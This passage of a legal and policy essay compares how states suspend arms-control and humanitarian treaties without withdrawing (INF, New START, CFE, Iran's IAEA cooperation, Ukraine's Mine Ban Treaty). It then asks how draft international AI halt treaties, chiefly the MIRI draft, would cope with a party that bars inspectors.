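Russia responded within days, on 2 February according to Pifer and on 4 February according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). "We are suspending it too," Putin said. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called the American accusations unfounded and said that the United States had itself been in breach since 1999, when it began testing combat drones that he likened to the banned cruise missiles. Russia had let that complaint run for 20 years, which made it a weak ground for suspension, but Russia hardly needed a ground of its own. If the American suspension was lawful, Russia no longer had a duty to the United States to destroy its missile. A state that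 answers a breach by suspending the treaty releases the violator too. The Biden administration avoided that result under New START in 2023 by taking countermeasures instead.

The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019. In a statement that day, reproduced in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), the United States said that Russia had not destroyed the missile and was "solely responsible for the treaty's demise". The withdrawal settled the question of whether the ban still bound the United States.

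However, combining suspension with withdrawal weakened the notice period, which gives the other parties the benefit of a treaty for some time after a state decides to leave. The United States released itself from the ban after one day instead of six months, and any state that can plausibly claim a material breach could do the same.

### Iran's law on nuclear inspections

Iran is one of the NPT members that promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III of the treaty requires these states to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Iran accepted these checks in a safeguards agreement with the agency. Article X, a supreme-interests clause, allows Iran to leave the NPT on three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The safeguards agreement lasts for as long as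 Iran belongs to the NPT, so Iran has no lawful way to end the inspections while remaining a member.

In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day war. On 25 June Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, with 221 of the 223 members present in favour, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*. President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it on 2 July.

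The law was to apply until Iran had full guarantees of its sovereignty, its territorial integrity and the security of its nuclear scientists and facilities, according to the Guardian Council, which vets Iranian legislation (Shafaq News, *Iran approves law to halt IAEA cooperation*). Iran's Supreme National Security Council decides whether inspectors may visit a site (The Washington Times, 2025) and when Iran's conditions are satisfied (IAEA, 2025). Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran suspends cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog* reports that the text named no concrete steps, which left the government free to admit or refuse inspectors.

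The day after the signing, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that Iran remained committed to the NPT and to its safeguards agreement. He wrote in a post that Iran would channel cooperation through the security council "for obvious safety and security reasons" (The Irish Times, *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister*, 2025). It is hard to see what commitment to the safeguards agreement could mean under the new law, because the agreement consists almost entirely of duties to report and to admit inspectors. Iran formally kept its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. But the NPT itself requires the inspections, so Iran was refusing an obligation under the treaty as well as those under the safeguards agreement.

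Iran had a serious grievance, since the IAEA's General Conference had resolved that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter and international law. But the IAEA, the other party to the safeguards agreement, had not carried out the strikes, so Iran could not easily treat them as a breach of that agreement. Damage and danger could excuse a delay in admitting inspectors to the bombed sites, but only for as long as the danger lasted, as with Hungary's plea of necessity over the Danube dams. That excuse does less to justify withholding information about where the uranium is, although Iran could answer that such information would help its enemies choose targets. Russia made a similar argument about its nuclear bases.

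According to the IAEA figure in Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. Bomb-grade uranium is about 90 percent enriched. The IAEA does not know how much of that stock remains or where it is. Iran had declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due there the next day, but the attacks prevented the visit. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

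The stoppage was not complete at first. In a letter of 12 July 2025, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi urged Iran to restore normal cooperation. By November, inspectors had returned to sites that the attacks had not damaged. Mehr News Agency quoted Grossi as counting more than 12 inspections, but TRT World's *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation* reported him as saying that full inspections had not resumed.

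A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit Iranian nuclear facilities. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September but did not get into any other facility. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) calls this the agency's only visit since the June 2025 strikes. That conflicts with Grossi's count from November 2025, so the claim is probably true only for the period since the second war began.

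In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, its first referral of Iran in 20 years. The CFE Treaty and New START had no outside body that could formally find a country in non-compliance. But the finding has limited force, because the United States, which bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Russia can both veto a Security Council resolution.

The agency said in a report of 13 November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The finding means that the checks have failed, but it does not show that Iran has diverted anything, and Iran denies seeking a bomb. Five days later Grossi said that the agency had been unable to keep a continuous record of Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months, as Asharq Al-Awsat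 reported. Inspectors who return will therefore have to reconstruct what happened to the material in that time, and they may not be able to.

Grossi has proposed a gradual return of inspectors in technical steps. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. The IAEA cannot satisfy such conditions, just as New START's commission could not have ended American aid to Ukraine.

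### Ukraine and the Mine Ban Treaty

Parties to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, may not use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances". They must also destroy their stocks and clear mined land. Under Article 20 a state may withdraw on six months' notice if it fully explains its reasons. But if the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over.

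The Mine Ban Treaty entered into force for Ukraine in 2006, when the country held about 6.4 million mines. Ukraine had reduced the stock to about 3.4 million by 2020, according to *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (Lieber Institute, 2025), which Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry, wrote in a personal capacity. Russia never joined the treaty and has laid mines across Ukraine since its full-scale invasion. The two lawyers say that Ukraine wrote to the depositary in 2016 and 2018 about the problem of a party under attack by a state outside the treaty, and that nobody responded.

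Ukraine first tried to withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty, through a decree that President Volodymyr Zelensky signed on 29 June 2025, as Ukrinform reported in *Zelensky signs decree on Ukraine's withdrawal from anti-personnel mine ban convention* (2025). Campaigners replied that Article 20 would keep any withdrawal from taking effect during the war. A bill dated 11 July provided for suspension instead. Parliament passed it on 15 July with 299 votes from the 334 members present, and on 18 July Ukraine notified the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary.

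The notice, which the depositary circulated as the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is one sentence long. Ukraine suspended the treaty "in accordance with" the Vienna Convention but named no article and gave no reasons. The suspension began on 17 July, the day before the notice, and Ukraine did not claim special urgency.

Ukraine's law relies on Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances, and suspends the treaty until Russia's armed aggression ends completely, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine withdraws from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention as Parliament passes law*. In material accompanying the bill, the government said it had joined the treaty relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine. It also cited Russia's alleged intention to destroy Ukraine as a state and a nation. The foreign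 ministry had argued in June that nobody could have foreseen these circumstances and that the treaty now limited Ukraine's right of self-defence, RBC-Ukraine reported.

In *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argue against the suspension because the parties wrote the treaty for wartime. Its ban applies under any circumstances, it permits no reservations, and Article 20 delays withdrawal for a state at war. Ukraine may not have expected a war on this scale, but it joined knowing that the treaty would bind it in any war. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) adds that a suspension could amount to a prohibited reservation.

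Human Rights Watch and the clinic also cite Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, under which the Convention does not prejudge questions that arise from an outbreak of hostilities. They conclude that a state cannot invoke Article 62 because of a war. Article 73 leaves the effect of war to other rules of law and does not itself forbid a suspension, so their conclusion goes further than the text. The article still weakens Ukraine's position, because Ukraine's notice cited only the Convention.

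Zavorotko and Plotnikov concede part of this argument. They note that in 1941 the United States used the war to get out of a convention on how heavily merchant ships may be loaded, and they accept that this precedent hardly fits a treaty made for armed conflict. They think Ukraine needs a much more fundamental change than another war to justify its suspension. They suggest that the collapse of its security guarantees and an alleged genocide might qualify, but don't decide whether they do.

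The plea is even harder to make because Ukraine continued to treat the Mine Ban Treaty as binding for 11 years after Russia broke the Budapest assurances by seizing Crimea in 2014. The other grounds for not performing a treaty don't help Ukraine either. It cannot invoke a material breach, because Russia is not a party, and a countermeasure against Russia would not excuse Ukraine from duties it owes to other states.

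The treaty's president for that year, Japan's ambassador Ichikawa Tomiko, responded to Ukraine's suspension in July by expressing "deep concern" in *Treaty President on the Statement by Ukraine* (Ichikawa, 2025). Belgium, Austria and Switzerland objected through the depositary on 17 October 2025, three months after the suspension began. Norway followed on 20 October and Colombia on 4 December. Ireland objected directly to Ukraine, and New Zealand, France, Britain and Australia sent communications or made statements.

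The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) calls the suspension incompatible with international law, while condemning Russia's war. Belgium had itself invoked a fundamental change of circumstances less than two years earlier, when it suspended the CFE Treaty partly because of the same war. Belgium can defend treating the two treaties differently, since a state may leave the CFE Treaty at any time and the Mine Ban Treaty exists to govern conduct in war.

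The Mine Ban Treaty's parties met in Geneva from 1 to 5 December 2025, without Ukraine. In the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), they affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to engage with them. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* describes the negotiations as challenging and argues that accepting the suspension would have given states a way to escape their obligations in wartime. The CFE parties never adopted a similar joint finding about Russia.

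The finding has not changed Ukraine's course. Zavorotko and Plotnikov had written in October that the meeting had no power to judge violations and that its opinions would carry little authority in Ukraine. In June 2026 Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) cited indications that Ukraine had used mines since 2024, before the suspension, though the scale was unclear. By November Human Rights Watch was more definite. Its *Landmines* (2026), which accompanied an annual monitoring report, says that Ukraine violated the treaty by acquiring, producing and using newly assembled mines, some of them delivered by drone. Human Rights Watch still counts Ukraine among the 162 states bound by the treaty.

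### How a blocked exit leads to suspension

Ukraine was one of six states bordering Russia that decided in 2025 to give up the mine ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland were at peace, so they could give notice under Article 20 and leave six months later. The treaty's other parties noted these withdrawals "with regret" and acknowledged the five states' right to withdraw. Ukraine faced the most severe form of the same threat, but Article 20 did not let it leave until the war ended.

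The explanatory note to Ukraine's bill gives a different reason for the choice, saying that withdrawal was not advisable because Ukraine shares the treaty's aims and intends to comply again after the war. This may well be sincere, but Ukraine presumably shared those aims on 29 June, when Zelensky's decree called for withdrawal. The government more likely changed course because its lawyers had worked out what Article 20 would do. Zavorotko and Plotnikov describe the decree as "an effort to find a solution, not the solution itself".

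The negotiators of Article 20 wanted to stop states from abandoning the ban when it mattered most. The article seems to have changed the form of Ukraine's departure more than its conduct. If the other parties had accepted the suspension, it would have been easier than the withdrawal Article 20 blocked, since it took effect without notice or stated reasons. But the article gave the objectors their clearest argument. Ukraine is still a party and must still clear its minefields and destroy its stocks, which the treaty no longer requires of the five states that withdrew.

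Iran faced a milder version of the same pressure. It could have left the NPT, but it would have had to send its reasons to the Security Council, and other governments would probably have taken the notice as a decision to build a bomb. It could not withdraw from the inspections alone, so it had no lawful way to keep inspectors out while staying in the treaty.

The American and Ukrainian suspensions also covered the period when the exit clauses would have kept each state bound. Otherwise, the United States would have had to observe the INF ban for six more months, and Ukraine the mine ban until the war ended. The longer a treaty binds a state that has decided to leave, the more that state gains by suspending. This incentive does not explain Russia's choices in 2007 and 2023, because Russia could have left either treaty within months and chose to remain a party.

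## Why a state suspends instead of withdrawing

Ukraine suspended because it could not withdraw, and the same obstacle partly explains Iran's suspension. Russia, however, twice suspended a treaty that it could have left within months. The table compares the eight main cases, counting the allies' 2011 countermeasures as one.

| Case | Notice | Duties dropped | Duties kept | Ground claimed | Reply | Outcome |
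|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, CFE, 2007 | 150 days | Inspections, data, all limits | Seat in the consultative group, until 2015 | NATO enlargement, unratified adapted treaty | Six objections; allies performed until 2011 | Withdrew after almost 16 years |
| NATO allies toward Russia, CFE, 2011 | None | Data, notifications, accepting inspectors | Limits; everything toward other parties | Russia's non-performance | Russia called their motives understandable | No resumption before Russia left, 12 years later |
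| United States, INF, 2019 | One day | All | None | Russia's banned missile | Russia suspended too | Withdrew after six months |
| Russia, New START, 2023 | One week | Inspections, data, notifications, meetings | Numerical limits, as a promise | American policy on Ukraine, alleged American breach | US withheld data, barred inspectors, kept limits | Treaty expired after almost three years |
| Belarus, CFE, 2023 | None | Data and inspections, toward two states and later toward all | Performance toward the rest, until 2024 | Other parties' non-performance | Poland objected | Not resumed |
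| NATO states, CFE, 2023–24 | None to 150 days | All | None | Mostly a fundamental change of circumstances | No objections | Not resumed |
| Iran, nuclear inspections, 2025 | None | Cooperation with inspectors | NPT membership | Attacks on its nuclear sites | IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council | Partial return in 2025, then a new halt |
| Ukraine, Mine Ban Treaty, 2025 | None | All | None | Russia's war | Several objections; the parties rejected the suspension | Not resumed |

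### What the cases share and where they differ

A state that suspends a treaty usually stops cooperating with verification first. Russia under New START, the allies in 2011, Belarus and Iran all withheld data or shut out inspectors while leaving other duties formally in place. Russia claimed release from every CFE limit in 2007, but it announced no build-up, so the other parties' immediate loss was again the inspections and the data.

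Refusing an inspector takes effect the same day, takes almost no effort and is easy to reverse. It also hides what the state does next. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes the checks the United States lost. Russia had to declare twice a year how many warheads it had on the missiles at each base. Up to ten times a year, American inspectors could visit a base, pick one deployed missile and count its warheads. The risk of a surprise count discouraged false declarations, and satellites could not replace the inspections.

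Ukraine suspended the whole treaty at once because it wanted the weapon the treaty banned. The United States also suspended the whole INF Treaty at once, which it was already leaving.

Most of the grounds were political and concerned a war, an alliance or a hostile policy. Only the allies in 2011, the United States in 2019 and Belarus relied mainly on another party's failure to comply with the same treaty. No court or other outside body ruled on any of the eight cases. The Mine Ban Treaty's parties came closest when they declared in December 2025 that their treaty does not allow suspension, but they were themselves the other side in the dispute.

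The suspensions differ most in how much notice the state gave and whether it kept to the treaty's limits. Russia gave 150 days' notice before suspending the CFE Treaty in 2007 and a week's notice before suspending New START in 2023, but it kept only to New START's limits. The American suspension of 2019 was the only one with a fixed end.

### What a state gains by staying in

Russia's own statements show that it wanted the American limits to continue. On the day of Putin's speech in February 2023, the Russian Foreign Ministry urged the United States not to take steps that might hinder the treaty's resumption. That is close to the duty in Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, so Russia was invoking the law of treaties to restrain the United States while refusing American inspectors. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), issued as New START expired, says that Russia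 had kept the limits voluntarily because the core of the treaty still helped to reduce risks, and that the United States "followed suit". The United States held that the limits had bound both sides all along. If Russia had withdrawn, the American obligation would have ended too.

Suspension also gives a state something to trade. *Russia's Withdrawal from (Suspension of) the CFE Treaty* (2007), an early legal comment, describes Russia's notice as an attempt to make NATO change its position before the 150 days ran out. The pressure had some effect. Arms Control Today reported that by that November some NATO members were suggesting they could start ratifying the adapted treaty while Russian troops were still leaving Georgia and Moldova. The French and German foreign ministers had also written that the adapted treaty could be amended again once in force. In December Putin said that Russia would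 resume the treaty if the West ratified, according to JURIST's *Russia to resume Europe arms treaty if West ratifies* (2007), but no NATO state did. Russia seems to have had more leverage while the suspension was still a threat than afterwards.

Russia demanded much more in 2023. *The Method Behind Putin's New START Madness* (2023), by Eugene Rumer, a former American intelligence officer at the Carnegie Endowment, discusses an interview that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov gave Kommersant that January. According to Rumer, Ryabkov made Russia's return to compliance depend on the security guarantees that Moscow had demanded before it invaded Ukraine. *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), from the Warsaw research institute PISM, also treats the suspension as a way to force concessions over Ukraine. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's American negotiator, told Air & Space Forces Magazine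 that the United States would not change its policy on Ukraine because of the suspension. Rumer thinks Russia deliberately asked for more than Washington could give. If so, bargaining was not the main purpose of the suspension.

Rumer also suggests that Putin wanted to avoid the blame for ending arms control, and perhaps to provoke the United States into leaving first. Putin stressed the distinction in parliament, saying "Let me say it again" before repeating that Russia was not withdrawing, according to Sputnik (2023). The United States stayed in, but calling the move a suspension may have helped Russia elsewhere. China's Foreign Ministry did not criticise the suspension and hoped that the two sides would settle their differences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Did Putin just inch Russia and the U.S. closer to nuclear war?* (2023). When New START expired, the Kremlin could express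 regret and complain that Washington had not answered Putin's offer to extend the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

Suspending also had a disadvantage for Russia. The State Department found Russia in violation year after year, whereas the United States accepted its 2023 withdrawal from the CFE Treaty as consistent with that treaty. A state that suspends a treaty may avoid blame for ending it, but faces continuing accusations of violating it.

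Russian officials often spoke of coming back. In 2007 one insisted that Russia was not "closing the door" (RFE/RL, *Russia Suspends Participation In Key Arms Treaty*, 2007), and in 2023 the Foreign Ministry said that the New START decision could be reversed (Interfax, *Decision to suspend New START could be reversible*). An easy return to New START was valuable because a successor treaty would have needed the approval of the US Senate, which Rumer thought almost impossible to get, whereas a Russian return needed no American vote.

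Domestic law is the weakest explanation. Article 37(4) of Russia's treaty law explains the form of the 2007 decree, but not why the suspension lasted 16 years. It also doesn't explain why Russia suspended New START in 2023 instead of withdrawing, since both houses of parliament approved the suspension the day after Putin's speech and would hardly have delayed a withdrawal.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these motives combine. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Suppose a state values the other side's limits at 4 points and the other side's data and inspections at 1, and loses 4 by carrying out its own duties. If it withdraws, both sides are free of their duties, and it loses 1 in blame for ending the treaty. If it suspends, it stops carrying out its duties altogether and loses 2, because the others keep accusing it of a breach.

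| The state's choice | The other side's reply | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perform | Performs | 4 + 1 − 4 | 1 |
| Suspend | Keeps performing everything | 4 + 1 − 2 | 3 |
| Suspend | Keeps its limits, withholds data and inspections | 4 − 2 | 2 |
| Suspend | Answers in kind and drops everything | 0 − 2 | −2 |
| Withdraw | Free of the treaty | 0 − 1 | −1 |

Suspension is a state's best choice if the other side keeps to its limits and its worst if the other side doesn't. The other side's restraint must be worth more than 1 to the state for suspension to beat withdrawal, and more than 3 for it to beat compliance. If the other side responds only by withholding data, the state's payoff from suspending falls from 3 to 2, which is still more than it would get by complying, so this response gives it no reason to resume complying.

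The state has to guess how the other side will reply. Let *p* be the chance that the other side stops complying entirely, and assume that otherwise it withholds only data and inspections. Suspension is then worth 2(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 2 − 4*p*. It is better than withdrawing if *p* is below three quarters, and better than performing the treaty if *p* is below one quarter. A state can lower *p* by promising to respect the limits itself, and it gives up little by doing so if it had no plans to exceed them. If it guesses wrong, it can still withdraw later.

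Dropping the limits is the only reply in the table that makes the suspending state regret suspending, but it also destroys what the other side may most want to keep.

### How well the example fits

*Russia Unflinching on CFE Treaty Suspension*, in Arms Control Today, reports that several allies tested the CFE suspension in spring 2008 by requesting inspections, and that Russia refused every request. The allies still kept sending their data until November 2011 and kept to their limits after that. The United States also kept to New START's central limits until the treaty expired. Russia resumed neither treaty, as the example predicts when the other side still observes its limits.

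By contrast, when the United States suspended the INF Treaty, Russia did the same within days, so the American suspension preserved no Russian restraint. The United States had already given notice of withdrawal and was not counting on Russian restraint.

Russia's withdrawal from the CFE Treaty fits less well, because the allies were still observing their limits in 2023. Those limits had become of little value to Russia, since NATO's holdings were far below them and Finland, whose entry into the alliance Russia called the last straw, had no CFE limits at all. But NATO had also been well under its ceilings in 2007, when Russia suspended the treaty, so this doesn't explain why Russia waited 16 years to withdraw. Russia may have waited partly because an unused membership placed almost no burden on it.

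The calculation explains little about Iran or Ukraine. The IAEA has no weapons limits for a state to drop, and Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Iran and Ukraine stayed in because leaving was difficult or, for Ukraine, impossible during the war.

### Whether a half-observed treaty is better than none

The best argument for tolerating a suspension is that states can keep observing a treaty's limits after inspections stop. Almost two years after Russia suspended New START, the U.S. State Department had high confidence that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. The United States was still following the treaty's procedures that year to dismantle some of its own missiles. Most of the other CFE parties also kept limiting their forces until Russia formally withdrew.

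Staying in New START also had few disadvantages for the United States. Rumer argued in 2023 that the treaty did not impede American modernisation, and that Washington should publicly hold Russia to its promise to observe the limits.

But limits lose value the longer they go unchecked. The State Department judged that Russia probably stayed within the warhead limit in 2023, but reported that Russia may have slightly exceeded it for part of 2024. In December 2024 Russia repeated its promise to respect the limits but declined to discuss the American concerns. The department conceded that inspections and data would have reduced the doubt but not removed it.

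Michaela Dodge, a critic of the Biden administration's policy, objects to the reassuring tone of such assessments. She argues in *Next Steps in Arms Control?* (Dodge 2025) that they delayed tougher action against Russia and prioritized preserving a failed agreement. This is a fair warning against complacency but a weaker argument for leaving, because an American exit would have released Russia from its promise without giving the United States any more information about Russian warheads.

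The hope that a suspending state will return has much less support. None of the eight cases ended in a return to full performance. Iran came closest, admitting inspectors to undamaged sites in 2025 before a second war stopped most visits. Two suspensions ended in withdrawal, and one ended when the treaty expired. The allies replaced their partial measures of 2011 with a full suspension. Even the New START inspections that both governments agreed to pause in 2020 never resumed.

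There are only eight cases, and four are still unresolved. They also come from disputes between hostile states, often at war, and a brief pause that ended well would have left less of a record. Even so, a government deciding how to respond to a suspension should expect the other state to stay out of the treaty. The reason to keep observing the limits itself is the other state's restraint in the meantime, which lasted almost three years under New START.

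## How draft AI halt treaties would handle a suspension

No AI halt treaty exists. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, wrote in July that efforts to reach one were "still in very early stages". American and Chinese contacts on AI have not moved beyond dialogue since then. Researchers have published draft terms, and three of these proposals describe how a halt might work and how it might end. None has a rule for a party that stops meeting its obligations without withdrawing.

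### Three proposals and their exit terms

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and allow runs above 10²² only under inspection. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or equivalent hardware, would have to keep them in a declared facility open to inspectors. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. Other articles require monitoring of chip factories and restrict research into more efficient training.

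The MIRI agreement would have no end date, but a party could withdraw under a supreme-interests clause with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to either permanently disable its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment or transfer them to coalition-approved control outside its territory. Scher and colleagues made exit hard because one country leaving to race ahead might lead others to do the same.

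*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a conditional halt. Developers could continue to train large models while AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI, audited them. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that its development paused. The proposal is a list of provisions and has no exit terms. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state in such a treaty might have no clear lawful way to leave, which is the position that led Ukraine to suspend the Mine Ban Treaty.

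Finke's paper is about how a limit on training should end. It recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

| | MIRI agreement | Conditional treaty | Finke's terms |
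|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the halt | Entry into force | A finding of unacceptable risk | Entry into force |
| Who judges | A technical body under a US-Chinese council | AI safety institutes | A new organisation proposes when to relax the limit |
| Duration | Unlimited | Not stated | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice and loss of chips | Not stated | Four months' notice |

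Finke's notice period protects a party that wants to leave, while MIRI's 12 months protect the parties that remain. Finke considers a country outside the treaty that buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre. Companies have built such a facility in about four months at the fastest, so the parties need to be free of the treaty within that time to stay ahead. In MIRI's case, the remaining parties use the 12 months to make sure that the leaver cannot build superintelligence afterwards.

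Because MIRI's notice period is longer, a state that wants to leave has more reason to suspend instead. Suspending would also let it keep all its advanced chips, because the duty to give them up begins only when a state gives notice of withdrawal. Finke's shorter period reduces the incentive to suspend but doesn't remove it.

None of these proposals discusses the problem. Finke mentions Russia's suspension of New START in an appendix but sets aside how parties should handle a withdrawal they consider illegitimate. Scher and colleagues cite the INF Treaty as one that ended when a party withdrew, but don't mention that both sides had suspended it six months earlier.

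### Barring inspectors under the MIRI draft

If the United States or China copied Russia's conduct of 2023, it would bar foreign inspectors from its data centres and stop updating its register of chips, citing the other country's hostile policy. It would declare that it remained a party to the treaty and would keep its training runs below the limit.

None of the 15 articles in the MIRI draft mentions suspension, so a state that wanted to suspend the treaty would need a ground from the general law of treaties. Article I obliges each party to carry out every verification measure in the text. Article V requires an updated register of chip clusters at least every 90 days, and Article VII requires parties to accept continuous on-site checks. Article VI does guard against a state breaking out of the agreement, by letting the Executive Council, the coalition's governing body, cap chip production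 so that no party can build up a stock to use "after withdrawal".

A state that wanted to suspend the treaty could try Russia's CFE argument that a right to withdraw includes a right to suspend. The argument fits this draft badly because Article XV requires a withdrawing state to give a year's notice and surrender its chips, and a suspending state would presumably have to do the same.

A plea of fundamental change would also be difficult. Finke suggests it might succeed if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties. But anyone negotiating a halt would foresee that danger, and Article 62 of the Vienna Convention excludes changes the parties foresaw. The MIRI draft also provides for adapting the limits as AI changes and for a review conference every three years. The International Court of Justice counted provisions of this kind against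 Hungary in the Danube case.

The suspension would therefore probably be unlawful, as the United States said Russia's was. The other parties would then have to rely on the draft's articles on verification and enforcement.

Article VII(3) comes closest to addressing a suspension. It requires owners to power off their chips if the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's permanent staff, judges that its methods cannot give enough assurance that the chips are not doing prohibited work. Inspectors or other approved means must then confirm that the chips stay off. Barring inspectors would remove that assurance, so it should trigger the duty to power off. New START had no such rule, so Russia's missiles could lawfully stay on alert when American inspectors could no longer visit them.

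This clause has two weaknesses if a country suspends the agreement. Each member of the Executive Council may veto the Technical Body's decisions, so either country could block the finding against itself. A country that claimed to have suspended the whole agreement would also claim that the suspension covered this duty.

Article VII(5) allows inspectors less physical access to facilities that are sensitive for national security. A government could keep inspectors out without declaring a suspension by stretching that exception to cover most of its data centres, much as Russia stretched New START's temporary exemptions in 2022.

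**Approving permitted training.** Article IV requires inspectors from both the United States and China to be present at any training facility and to approve in writing each run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. If either country suspended the treaty and called its inspectors home, as Russia in effect did, nobody could approve a run of that size anywhere in the coalition. Parties that kept to the agreement would have to stop such training, unless an existing exemption covered it, while the suspending state trained unobserved. They could justify their own runs as countermeasures or start ignoring the approval rule, but either would weaken the treaty further.

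**Challenge inspections.** Under Article X, a party with credible information about a suspected site can request a special inspection, which the Executive Council must approve by consensus. The host must then grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the inspected party and the requesting party must accept the inspectors. A suspending state on the Council could block the inspection by voting against it, reject the inspectors or refuse them access to the site.

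Article XI, on dispute resolution, gives an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues chose five days because the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten and AI moves faster. If the explanation does not satisfy the complainant, the Council can help settle the matter. If it finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the party to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. But the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision.

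Article XII lets any party take "protective actions" alone, without a Council vote, against a state that is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The party needs credible evidence of activities "aimed at developing or deploying" superintelligence, in violation of Article I or Articles IV to VIII. Except in emergencies, it must first try other means, such as sanctions and visa bans.

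Barring the regular inspectors violates Article VII, which is on that list, but refusing a challenge inspection violates only Article X, which isn't. In either case, the refusal is weak evidence of what the government is building. Article II helps a little, because it presumes that unauthorised development above the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. But the other parties would first need evidence that a training run had crossed the limit, which the inspectors would have supplied.

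Force is also a poor remedy against a nuclear power. Article XII commits the parties not to retaliate against a justified protective action, but a state that claimed to have suspended the agreement would also claim release from that promise. The article invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and neither a refused inspection nor a training run is one. Trade restrictions are more realistic, though the draft gives no way to apply them quickly.

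Article XV would not apply, because the state would not have given notice. The state would keep its chips, which only parties may own, and its purchases of more chips from other parties would still carry a presumption of approval. If it were the United States or China, it would also keep receiving all the information that the Technical Body collected, because Article X forbids the body to withhold any from those two countries. Russia likewise kept receiving NATO's data after 2007.

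### A council that the accused can block

The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions, a word the draft does not define. A lawyer could argue that a ruling on a complaint is reactive and needs less than consensus, but the text provides no other voting rule. It also doesn't require an accused member to abstain. Each country could therefore block a finding against itself.

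Amendments take effect by consensus of the Council, so a Council member that suspended the treaty could also veto a rule against suspension. Council members must also agree on the coalition's regular budget and pay for it. If one of the two members stopped paying, the Technical Body could lose a large part of its income.

The Director-General, who heads the Technical Body, may act alone to tighten the training limits when waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. But a lower limit would bind only the states that were still complying.

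Scher and colleagues chose a small council because the agreement cannot work without the two leading AI powers and is easier to adapt with fewer vetoes. That reasoning holds as long as both powers want the halt. The council could vote against a smaller party that suspended, so the gap is widest for the states with the most chips.

Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids the veto. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft's Executive Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Each member has one vote, and a simple majority can approve a challenge inspection.

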